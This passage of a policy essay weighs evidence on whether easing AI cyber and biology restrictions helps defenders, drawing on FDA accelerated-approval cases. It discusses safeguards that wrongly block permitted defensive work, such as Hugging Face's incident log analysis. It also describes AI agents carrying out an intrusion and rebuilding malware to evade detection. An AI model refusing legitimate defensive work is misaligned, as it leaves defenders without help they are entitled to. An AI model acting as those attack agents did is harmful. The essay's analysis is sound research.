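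In at least one case, Mythos Preview helped staff at a bank in the Glasswing programme detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account, though the bank might have caught it anyway. Anthropic does not say that the programme has made the world much safer. When it introduced a new effort to support defenders in October, it wrote that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

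### The benefit of the model and the benefit of the easing

Even a proven benefit from Mythos would not show that easing a restriction caused it. Defenders who can't get the eased model can still use the restricted version, other companies' models, open-weight models and ordinary scanners. The easing should get credit only for what it adds to the best of these:

*Benefit of the easing = result with the eased model − result with the best tools available without it*

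Suppose a company fixes 30 serious flaws a year with ordinary tools, 50 with the restricted model and 54 once its restrictions are eased. Easing the restrictions added four fixes, but the company could truthfully announce 54, or 24 more than without AI.

The best public comparison of two models comes from work on Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. Because Mozilla owns the code and fixed what it found, this evidence covers repair as well as discovery, unlike most. But the more than tenfold difference comes from two separate efforts, which may have differed in time, money and experience. It also compares a newer model with an older one, rather than the same model under two sets of safeguards.

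OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5-Cyber have the same limitation. The June version scored higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into exploits (39.5% vs. 25.95%) and at finding flaws in complex software (69.8% vs. 63.1%). But OpenAI had made it both more capable and more permissive, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. An earlier preview differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, so comparing defenders who used it with defenders who used GPT-5.5 would have come much closer to measuring the effect of easing restrictions.

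Some results suggest that misuse restrictions aren't the main constraint on defenders. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By then, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, most of them presumably found with the stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code. In the open-source test described earlier, Mythos 5.1 found flaws no more often than Opus 5, which was already public.

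Defenders can also get a strong model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Security has run its scans on Mythos 5 since August. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an exploit. If this service gives companies most of the benefit of direct access at much lower risk, the case for easing restrictions on direct access becomes weaker. The service won't suit some defenders, such as incident responders and penetration testers, who have to ask questions that nobody could build into a fixed product.

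For those users, refusals are more relevant evidence. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, older models refused some of the defenders' requests. The newest safeguards interrupt defenders too. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes how a classifier stopped Opus 5.5 in the middle of a programming session and passed the work to the weaker Opus 4.8. Van de Meer applied for vetted access the same day. Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while it investigated an intrusion.

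A refusal rate measures how often safeguards block defenders, but not how much this harms their work. A student might rephrase the request and lose a minute, or give up and leave the system exposed. The competition could measure this harm if its organisers gave some teams the restricted model and others the eased one, then compared how long each team kept its systems running. Professional attackers already take part, so the results would include failed attacks, which Glasswing's figures lack.

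Past competitions mostly didn't test whether easing restrictions helps defenders. In 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together the finalists found 54, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, they could calculate the share found, which isn't possible from Codex Security's totals. The challenge showed that AI systems can find and patch flaws without human help, but it had no group of human defenders working without AI and didn't compare restricted with unrestricted models.

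### Benefits claimed in biology

There is even less evidence of benefit in biology. For the August change to Fable 5, Anthropic published the fall in blocked requests, which shows fewer interruptions but not whether anyone's research improved. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme sponsors vetted users' access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names the first partners and their aims but gives no measured results. That is reasonable for a launch, and the right-hand column below suggests what OpenAI could measure next.

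| Partner | Stated aim | A result that would show a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Screen DNA orders, including new designs, for danger | It catches more dangerous test orders without raising more false alarms |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Identify stronger candidates for drugs and other countermeasures | A larger share of its candidates work in laboratory tests |
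| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Screen altered enzymes faster | It finds more useful enzymes per month of laboratory work |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations | Develop vaccines against epidemics faster | Its vaccine candidates reach clinical trials sooner |

DNA screening would be the easiest to test. An independent group could prepare a few thousand orders, some harmless and some imitating dangerous designs, and run them through the screening system with GPT-Rosalind, with the ordinary GPT-5.5 and with neither. It would have an answer in days. Vaccine work takes years, and many things besides an AI model affect its speed, so OpenAI would have to compare many similar projects or measure an earlier step, such as the time needed to choose a candidate.

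Each comparison should include the ordinary model, because it may already be good enough. In OpenAI's laboratory tests, described earlier, the permissive biology version had no consistent advantage over GPT-5.5. Much defensive work, such as modelling an epidemic or summarising research, may rarely trigger a safeguard. Easing restrictions would add little to that work, however useful the model is.

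### A staggered admission study

Developers could measure the benefit of easing cyber restrictions with little extra work, because they already admit vetted users in batches. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the best cyber tools, and it can't check them all at once. If more eligible organisations apply than it can admit, it could set the order of admission by lottery. Those still waiting would be the control group until they were admitted. The lottery would not reduce the total amount of access. An organisation with an urgent need, such as a hospital under attack, could be admitted immediately and left out of the study.

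The waiting organisations would keep using whatever they liked, including Fable 5.1 with its public safeguards. Admitted organisations would get Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, so the difference between the two groups would measure the effect of easing restrictions rather than of using a different model. A third group could receive only the results of scans run with Mythos 5.1, to show how much of the benefit is available without direct access.

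The main outcome would be the time until an organisation installs a patch for a serious flaw. Researchers need to measure this time from the same starting point in both groups. They can't simply use the date an organisation finds a flaw, because the eased model might help it find more. An organisation that found 100 flaws and fixed 50 would look worse than one that found ten and fixed eight, even though it fixed more flaws.

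They could save a copy of each organisation's code and a list of its installed software on the day the lots are drawn. At the end, an independent team would search all the saved copies for flaws with the best tools then available and check when, if ever, the organisation fixed each one. The team would disclose any unfixed flaws immediately. Since the search comes last, nobody would have to keep a known flaw secret from its owner during the study. Flaws still open at the end would count as open, which would avoid the problem with the two-week average. The team should use several companies' models as well as human experts, because a search with Mythos alone would favour organisations that had used Mythos.

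The number of organisations matters much more than the number of flaws. Suppose that organisations normally patch 40% of serious flaws within 90 days and that access raises this to 50%. If all flaws were independent, about 384 in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a well-run company fixes most of its flaws and a badly run one fixes few, so 20 flaws from one company carry much less information than 20 from different companies. The adjustment is:

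*Flaws needed = flaws needed if independent × [1 + (flaws per organisation − 1) × correlation]*

The correlation measures how similar flaws in the same organisation are in whether they get fixed. With 20 flaws per organisation and a correlation of 0.2, the study needs 4.8 times as many flaws as it would if they were independent, or about 92 organisations in each group. Finding 200 flaws per organisation would reduce that only to about 78. This also makes 129,000 flaws from a limited number of partners weaker evidence than they seem.

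| Effect of the easing | Organisations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Patches installed within 90 days rise from 40% to 50% | About 92 |
| Patches installed within 90 days rise from 40% to 45% | About 367 |
| Organisations suffering a serious breach in a year fall from 5% to 2.5% | About 900 |

A study would therefore need about 184 organisations to detect the ten-point rise, only slightly more than Anthropic admitted to its programme in June. Detecting smaller benefits would require a programme several times that size.

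Findings will spread from admitted organisations to waiting ones. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that large US banks with access to Mythos passed findings on to smaller banks without it. A software maker's patch also protects its customers in both groups. This spread is good for security, but it narrows the difference between the groups and so makes the easing look less useful than it is. Researchers could randomly assign access to whole groups of connected organisations instead of single ones, and record where each fix came from.

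The comparison could also overstate the benefit of access, because organisations that expect access in three months might put off a large search until then. The researchers could check for this by comparing the waiting organisations' patching with their own record from before they applied. They should also count patches that broke something and the hours outside maintainers spent on reports, since an admitted company can improve its own security by giving volunteers more work.

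The study would use installed patches as its main outcome instead of breaches because serious breaches are so rare that detecting even a halving would take about 1,800 organisations and a full year (last row of the table), by which time open-weight models would probably have caught up. Installed patches are much closer to the real goal than flaws found, but they are still a surrogate measure, and doctors have sometimes prescribed drugs that improved a surrogate without helping patients live longer.

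## What medicine learned from approving drugs before the proof was complete

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted some drugs a conditional approval called accelerated approval. It had done so about 280 times by the end of 2021. The record shows how often a promising surrogate measure correctly predicted clinical benefit, and how hard it is to withdraw something people have begun to rely on.

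### How accelerated approval works

To win ordinary approval, a company must show that its drug improves the outcome that matters, such as survival, or a surrogate that researchers have already validated. Accelerated approval asks for less at first. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance document, describes the legal test and the duties that follow:

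1. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition. The FDA considers how severe and how rare the condition is, and whether patients have other treatments.
2. The company shows that the drug affects a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". An early clinical result can serve instead.
3. The FDA approves the drug, and the company must run a confirmatory study, usually a randomised trial.
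4. If the study succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. If it fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

The FDA approved the lung cancer drug Zepzelca through this process in 2020 for people whose cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. A larger trial then failed to show that the drug helped patients live longer, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). It left in place a separate approval for using Zepzelca with another drug as maintenance treatment. An AI developer could likewise restore restrictions for one kind of request or one group of users without cancelling the whole easing.

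The "reasonably likely" standard has no numerical threshold, so the FDA judges each surrogate case by case. The drug company must still argue why the surrogate should lead to the outcome. A developer that eases a restriction because defenders will find more flaws has often not argued why finding more flaws should lead to better security.

The FDA also warns that early approvals usually rest on smaller or shorter trials, which reveal less about rare or delayed side effects. The confirmatory study mainly establishes whether the drug helps. Easing AI restrictions usually raises more doubt about harm than about benefit, so the follow-up study would have to measure both. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI policy has concentrated on harm and rarely made developers prove a benefit, whereas the FDA evaluates the two in parallel.

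The European Union has a similar scheme, but its conditional marketing authorisation expires after a year. To renew it, a company must apply at least six months before the expiry date and report on the studies it still owes. The European Medicines Agency then reassesses whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A US accelerated approval lasts until the company or the FDA ends it.

An expiry date achieves little if regulators renew by habit. The EU authorised Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, on these terms in 2014. Later trials failed to confirm its benefit, but the European Commission kept renewing the authorisation until March 2025, when it refused.

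### How often the surrogate was right

Three studies tracked the outcomes of accelerated approvals. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* covers every kind of drug. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, JAMA, 2024) followed cancer drugs whose makers had had at least five years to finish their confirmatory trials. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* also covers cancer drugs but includes more recent approvals. Both cancer studies count each use of a drug separately.

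| Accelerated approvals | Converted to ordinary approval | Withdrawn | Not yet settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 1992 to 2021 (about 280) | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Cancer drugs, 2013 to 2017 (46 uses) | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Cancer drugs, 2012 to 2020 (90 uses) | 57% | 18% | 26% |

Conversion does not always mean that patients lived longer or better. Liu and colleagues found that 20 of the 46 uses (43%) improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials, 19 (41%) improved neither, and seven had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29, so at least nine conversions were for uses that had not shown either benefit. The 43% may be too high because the study relied on published data, as OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* notes.

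This can happen because many confirmatory studies measure another surrogate. In the JAMA study, 29 of 48 conversions relied on a surrogate. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs approved between 2012 and 2017 and found that, for 23 of them, every required trial used a surrogate as its main outcome. Using a surrogate can be reasonable, because slower tumour growth can be worth having in itself and a survival benefit is hard to detect once patients in the control group start taking the drug too. But confirming one surrogate with another still doesn't show whether patients live longer.

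Some researchers think the record is better than these trials suggest. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared patients in ordinary care and found that those with solid tumours had better outcomes on most of the drugs studied than on existing treatments. Such data include people whom trials leave out. However, patients who get a new drug early may be healthier or have better doctors, and some of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs.

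Confirmation is also slow. The American Association for Cancer Research's article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the unfinished trials in the JAMA study had been running for a median of 6.3 years after approval. For drugs that failed, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for those approved between 2013 and 2017. Part of that fall must be an artifact of the study's timing, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to leave the market by 2024. The two-week average for patching software flaws had the same weakness.

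Deadlines alone don't solve the problem. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the US had missed their deadlines.

Delay in completing a confirmatory trial is a bad sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* looked at 102 cancer drug uses that eventually won ordinary approval and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. One reason may be that a large benefit takes fewer patients and less time to detect. Another may be that companies delay testing drugs they have doubts about. If an AI developer's follow-up study is repeatedly delayed, outsiders should become more doubtful about the easing of restrictions.

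Eased AI restrictions may not disappoint at the same 41% rate as the cancer drugs, because software differs from oncology. But specialists at a regulator had to accept the cancer surrogates before anyone could sell the drugs, and nobody has put the surrogates used for AI through a comparable review.

### Starting the study before approval

Some confirmatory studies still had no final protocol or no patients more than a year after approval, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require that a study be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must also report their progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if they don't carry out the studies diligently.

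In the draft guidance, the FDA generally treats a study as under way if enrolment has begun, the target completion date is suitably early, and the company's progress and plans suggest the study will finish on time. If a study should be under way but isn't, the FDA doesn't intend to approve the drug until it is. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that Richard Pazdur, who led the agency's cancer centre, said he would hold to this even for a drug that appeared safe and effective.

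The rule exists because approval can ruin the study. Once patients can get a drug from their own doctor, they have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. If this problem looks especially serious, the FDA may require the company to finish enrolling patients before approval. It allows exceptions, for example when a trial depends on a disease outbreak that hasn't happened yet.

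A company can also plan one trial to supply both sets of evidence. Early results on the surrogate support the provisional approval, and the same patients stay in the trial until researchers can measure the real outcome.

### Makena and the cost of a slow withdrawal

The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women with a previous premature birth. The main evidence was a trial of 463 women, in which about 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo, and babies in the drug group were no healthier.

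The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena in 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The final decision came in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*) and about twelve years after the approval. In the meantime, pregnant women could still receive a drug whose side effects include blood clots and depression. According to Fortune (2023), it was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market. Earlier manufacturers had agreed to withdraw their drugs once the agency made its intentions clear.

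The manufacturer argued that the women in the second trial had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first, so the drug might still help women at high risk. This was a reasonable hypothesis, given the very different placebo results, but it was not evidence that the drug worked. A developer whose study finds no benefit could likewise argue that the wrong defenders took part. It can avoid much of that dispute by recruiting the kind of organisation it says easing restrictions will help, and by agreeing beforehand that a failed study will count.

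### Natalizumab's restricted return

Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, received accelerated approval in November 2004 after one year of results from two-year trials. In February 2005 its makers suspended sales because two trial participants had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection that is often fatal. Both had taken natalizumab with another multiple sclerosis drug. Just two cases caused alarm because the infection was practically unknown in people with multiple sclerosis.

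Investigators then re-examined about 3,100 people who had taken natalizumab in trials. They confirmed three cases in all and put the risk at roughly 1 in 1,000 over about 18 months of treatment, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000. The trials behind the approval could easily have missed a risk that small.

In June 2006 the FDA allowed natalizumab back on the market, mainly for use on its own, under a programme that restricts distribution and keeps a registry of patients. Prescribers, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients all have to enrol. Staff ask about new symptoms before each infusion, and doctors reassess patients after three months, six months and every six months after that. Many patients had told the agency they would accept the risk because the drug worked so well for them.

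As more people took natalizumab, researchers learned which patients were most at risk. By 2012 they had counted 212 infections among nearly 100,000 patients, or about 2 in 1,000. They could separate low-risk from high-risk patients partly by testing their blood for antibodies to the virus that causes the infection. The risk was below 0.1 in 1,000 for patients without the antibodies, and about 11 in 1,000 for those who had the antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had used natalizumab for more than two years.

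A developer could respond to serious misuse in the same way, by restoring the restrictions, investigating every admitted account and then easing them again for a narrower group. It would need to record from the start who had been given access. The natalizumab investigators could re-examine trial participants only because they knew who had taken the drug. But the developer might never find a marker as reliable as the blood test, because an attacker who learns what makes an account look suspicious can avoid it, while a patient cannot fake an absence of antibodies to get treatment.

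### Ending the clozapine restrictions

The case of clozapine is closer to easing AI restrictions, because the FDA removed restrictions from a drug already in use. Clozapine treats schizophrenia in people other drugs have not helped, but it can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. A US programme required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to enrol, and prescribers to submit blood-test results so that pharmacies could dispense the drug. The programme ended on 13 June 2025.

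In its review, the FDA (2025) asked whether clozapine's risk had changed since it approved the drug in 1989, whether doctors now understood that risk better, and how consistently they tested their patients' blood. It used published research, reports of side effects, and studies with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the FDA's own safety network. Together the studies covered 20 years and several kinds of health system.

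The FDA found that the risk was highest in the first months and never reached zero, but that doctors were much more aware of it than in 1989. Among 6,488 outpatients in the veterans' study, severe neutropenia occurred by the third month at a rate of 9.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to drug safety. Three months at that rate would affect about 1 patient in 400. The guide gives the risk as slightly less than 1%, which would be the risk over a whole year.

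In November 2024 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the programme's documentation of blood tests and compulsory education of doctors and pharmacists were "necessary to ensure safe use". They voted 14 to 1 that neither was (Healio, 2024). Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist in the majority, wanted to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach" (Psychiatric News, *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine*, 2024). Walter Dunn, the psychiatrist who dissented, favoured compulsory testing for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest (PsychiatryOnline). The FDA still tells doctors to test patients' blood, but pharmacies no longer have to check.

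Dunn fears that some doctors will test less often once nobody checks, and will notice a falling cell count too late. Data from a period of compulsory testing can't fully show whether this would happen, because they reflect how doctors behave when a patient's supply of the drug depends on the test. The FDA stopped enforcing parts of the programme in late 2021, so later data are more relevant. Similarly, a low rate of misuse while an AI filter is running is weak evidence of how much misuse would follow if the developer removed it.

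Patients and carers had the opposite worry, that the restrictions were keeping people from a drug they needed. Some advisers said the FDA and the manufacturers should also have surveyed doctors who don't prescribe clozapine and patients who don't take it, according to Citeline's *Beyond The REMS*. The programme's records covered only people who had met its requirements. A developer that surveys only its approved users makes the same mistake. It should also ask security teams that failed the vetting, gave up halfway or never applied.

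Dunn's proposal is a useful compromise even though he lost the vote. A regulator can keep a strict rule only for the period of greatest danger. An AI developer could likewise limit close checks to a new account's first weeks, or to the few kinds of request that could cause the most damage.

### Rules for an easing

The most useful rule to borrow is to start the follow-up study before easing the restriction. If a developer changes a filter for everyone on the same day, nobody is left on the old one for comparison, much as a trial loses its control group once the drug is approved. By analogy with the FDA's test, a developer planning the staggered admission study described earlier should enrol the first organisations and set a completion date before it admits anyone.

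An easing should also have an expiry date, after which the old restriction returns unless the developer renews the easing and publishes its reasons. Translarna shows that an expiry date alone is not enough. The developer also has to say in advance what evidence would justify a renewal, or it will tend to renew whenever nothing has obviously gone wrong.

The burden of proof should then fall on whoever wants the easing to continue. With Makena, the company could go on selling while the FDA built its case, so delay favoured the company. If the approval had lapsed automatically when the trial failed, the company would have had a reason to hurry. The burden also depends on how the question is worded. The FDA asked its clozapine advisers whether the restrictions were necessary, so doubtful evidence counted against keeping them. That was reasonable after 35 years of experience with the drug, but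 after a few weeks with a new model, the better question is whether the developer has shown that the restriction is unnecessary.

Letting easings lapse will end some good ones. In the earlier example with a $5 billion loss, easing was worth an average of $4.5 million a year without a review, and $7.5 million if a study settled the question after three months. If the study misses that date and the easing lapses, the average falls to about $1.1 million.

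The lapse rule is therefore worth having if it makes developers finish their studies. Suppose they finish on time in 30% of cases when the easing will continue whether or not they finish. The average result is then $5.4 million. A lapse rule does better if it raises the share of studies finished on time above about two-thirds. If developers would miss the date however much they stood to lose, the rule would do more harm than good in this example, though not if the danger were more likely.

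### How far the comparison holds

Most of the argument about drug-style rules for AI is about the larger question of whether a government should have to approve a model before its release. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that developers might have to wait until future models were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Stein and Dunlop had already recommended an approval gate at which developers would have to prove that their models were safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) designed such a scheme, based mainly on aircraft certification, and named among its main difficulties the lack of a complete list of safety requirements and of reliable experiments to test them. In August 2026, Sexton's *Check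 Before Launch* also argued for mandatory vetting.

Critics oppose vetting AI models the way the FDA vets drugs. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) calls the analogy "fundamentally misplaced" and predicts that technical decisions would become political. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that vetting would probably add little security while harming innovation and competition. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europe had it, and cites estimates that delays to it and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

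These objections are weaker against the rules proposed here. Accelerated approval exists because regulators accepted that waiting also kills people, and it lets patients take the drug while the study continues. A developer can also set rules for what evidence justifies easing its own restrictions, without a government licence. The Out of Control essay says it is reasonable for cyber defenders to get early access to powerful new tools.

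Another weakness of the analogy is who bears the risk. A person with multiple sclerosis who takes natalizumab accepts a small chance of a brain infection in return for a treatment that may keep them walking. If a developer eases a cyber restriction, a security company may benefit while a hospital's patients, who never agreed to the risk, are harmed by an attack that the change made possible. Some drugs also put other people at risk, as when overuse of antibiotics makes infections harder to treat, but for most drugs the patient bears most of the risk.

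AI Now makes a related distinction between the people who use an AI system and the people it is used on, so a developer can't justify easing restrictions by pointing out that its users accept the risk. FDA advisers hear from patients before they vote. The equivalent here would be to hear from likely victims, such as hospitals and water companies, as well as from the security firms that want access.

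Attackers also adapt to what they learn about a safeguard, whereas diseases don't respond to trial results, although bacteria can evolve resistance. A trial's finding that a heart drug is safe will probably still be true in ten years, but a safeguard test can go out of date within days if someone publishes a new jailbreak. Attackers also conceal what they do, while patients with side effects usually seek help. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends drug safety surveillance as a model for watching AI capabilities after release, but reports alone would miss much of the harm that people try to hide. An easing of restrictions therefore needs repeated tests, and it can never gain the lasting status that a drug gets when the FDA converts its accelerated approval to traditional approval.

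AI models change much faster than drugs. Out of Control's essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model is often in use. The confirmatory trials in the Medicare spending study had a median of 49 months to finish. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in about three months, and at that pace it would release about 16 versions in 49 months.

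A study that follows a single model will therefore often finish too late. Researchers can partly avoid this by studying the restriction's effect across several models. They could keep the restricted and eased groups running, move both to each new version on the same day, and compare their results. The developer would still have to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities for each version, because a restriction that hardly matters for one model may matter a great deal for the next.

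The developer also has a harder time defining exactly what it is approving. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that scientists can test a drug with a known formula, whereas a model behaves differently depending on its extra training, its users and the systems it connects to. The essay treats cyber as the exception, because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. This makes a model's abilities easier to measure, but it doesn't help predict who will use them. AI Now concludes that FDA-style checks suit a particular application better than a general model, because testers can't list all of a general model's possible harms in advance. An easing of restrictions is specific enough to benefit from such checks, since it allows stated requests from stated users.

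A developer can reverse a decision faster than the FDA, because it can close an account or restore a filter within minutes, without a hearing. But it can't recover what an attacker has already taken, since no search could find every copy of a working exploit. A drug is easier to recover. In 1937 a company sold a medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poison used in antifreeze. Certified Safe describes how FDA staff tracked down all 234 gallons that remained, though by then more than 100 people had died.

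Finally, a drug company cannot approve its own drug. AI Now argues that the FDA's power depends on controlling entry to the market and falls sharply once a product is on sale. It also argues that doctors and insurers provide a second check by refusing drugs they don't trust. A developer that eases its own safeguards acts as both company and regulator, and few outsiders can refuse the change. President Trump's June 2026 executive order creates a voluntary government review of the most capable models, but Just Security notes that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

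Informal oversight also has problems. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes drug-style approval but thinks the government's handling of Fable 5 may have been worse. Officials used export controls to force the model offline that summer and later let it return, without a public standard for what made it too dangerous or safe enough. Under a formal process, they would at least have had to give reasons that companies and scientists could challenge. The same complaint applies to developers who ease restrictions without publishing their criteria, because neither the defenders who want access nor the people at risk can tell whether the developers have met them.

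## What single incidents can and cannot show

When a doctor sees something unexpected in a patient taking a drug, they can publish a description, known as a case report. A case report can reveal a harm that nobody was looking for, sometimes long before any study of the drug finishes, but it can't show how common the harm is. For example, two brain infections halted sales of natalizumab, but investigators couldn't estimate the rate of infection until they had re-examined the people in the drug's trials.

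Calculating a rate of harm requires counting the people who were not harmed as well as those who were. If a safety classifier obstructs one of 100 security teams that use a model during an attack, the true rate probably lies between 0.03% and 5.4%. If nobody knows how many teams used the model, the rate could be almost anything. Published cases are also a skewed sample, because a team that got the help it needed has little reason to write about it, and a company that was breached may prefer to keep quiet.

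Surprising cases are also more informative. Wrongly blocked requests, unlike the natalizumab infections, are common, so another example hardly changes the estimate of how often they happen. It may still show that the blocks are stopping a kind of work nobody had considered. Three incidents from 2026 have featured in arguments about AI restrictions, and some people have drawn broader conclusions from each than it supports.

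### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents carried out the attack from start to finish. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran their code on one of the company's servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The model helped the team finish the reconstruction in hours instead of the usual days.

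Some commentators drew broad lessons from the incident. The software developer Simon Willison called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. The think tank CEPA used it to argue that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

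That caution seems right. The disclosure omits the name of any provider, how many requests the safeguards blocked, and how much time the team lost. The delay may have been short, since Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself. A hospital without those resources might have had no alternative. The case shows that safeguards can stop urgent defensive work, but not how often they do or how much damage results.

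### Looser rules, a better filter or earlier access

Looser rules would have helped only if the existing rules prohibited the work. Anthropic published four classes of cyber use that month, and it classifies log analysis and incident response as benign. If Fable 5 was one of the models Hugging Face tried, Anthropic's policy already allowed the analysis. Other companies may have had stricter policies. The log could also have fallen into two of Anthropic's classes, because it contained the attacker's command-and-control material (used to direct hijacked computers), and Anthropic prohibits help with building that.

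A more accurate filter would be a better remedy, though CTech, an Israeli technology news site, notes that the text of a command often doesn't show whether the user is authorized to issue it. This uncertainty matters less when the request is to reconstruct a finished attack, because a timeline of past events is less useful to an attacker than a new exploit. A filter that weighed the model's output more heavily than what the user pastes in could probably allow more of this work.

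But attackers could exploit such a filter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts it banned, describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it escaped detection. Such a group would find an analysis of why its last attack failed useful.

A filter's error rate that is tolerable for someone who asks a few questions can make a model nearly unusable for a large investigation. If a team submits a log of 17,000 actions in batches of 100, it makes 170 requests. A filter that wrongly blocks 5% of them would block eight or nine on average. If errors are independent, a 1% error rate would still give the team an 82% chance of at least one block. For a 90% chance of finishing without interruption, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 1,600.

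Hugging Face could remove the credentials from its log of the incident and share it with developers, who could each run it through their old and new filters. One log isn't enough to estimate a general false-positive rate, but the test would show whether a change had fixed a known failure. The 60% fall in cyber false positives that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 doesn't show whether this failure was fixed, because it covers many kinds of request.

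The case most strongly supports arranging access in advance. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access programme only after the attack. By October, Anthropic had an access level for vetted defenders that covered incident response and malware analysis, and it aimed to review applications within two days. Even that is too slow in an emergency. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the intruder went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

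Cory Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, proposes admitting defenders on an emergency basis during major incidents and logging everything they do. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to military commands and has a commercial interest in the access rules. The proposal is sensible, but an impostor could easily use an emergency as a pretext to gain access. A developer could reduce this risk by checking organisations' identities and contacts beforehand, then giving an organisation the extra access only when it reports an attack.

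Even advance access would not meet every need. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work, and it generally requires them to let it retain their data. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, which kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, which would be worthwhile even if commercial filters made no mistakes.

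### The danger from reduced safeguards

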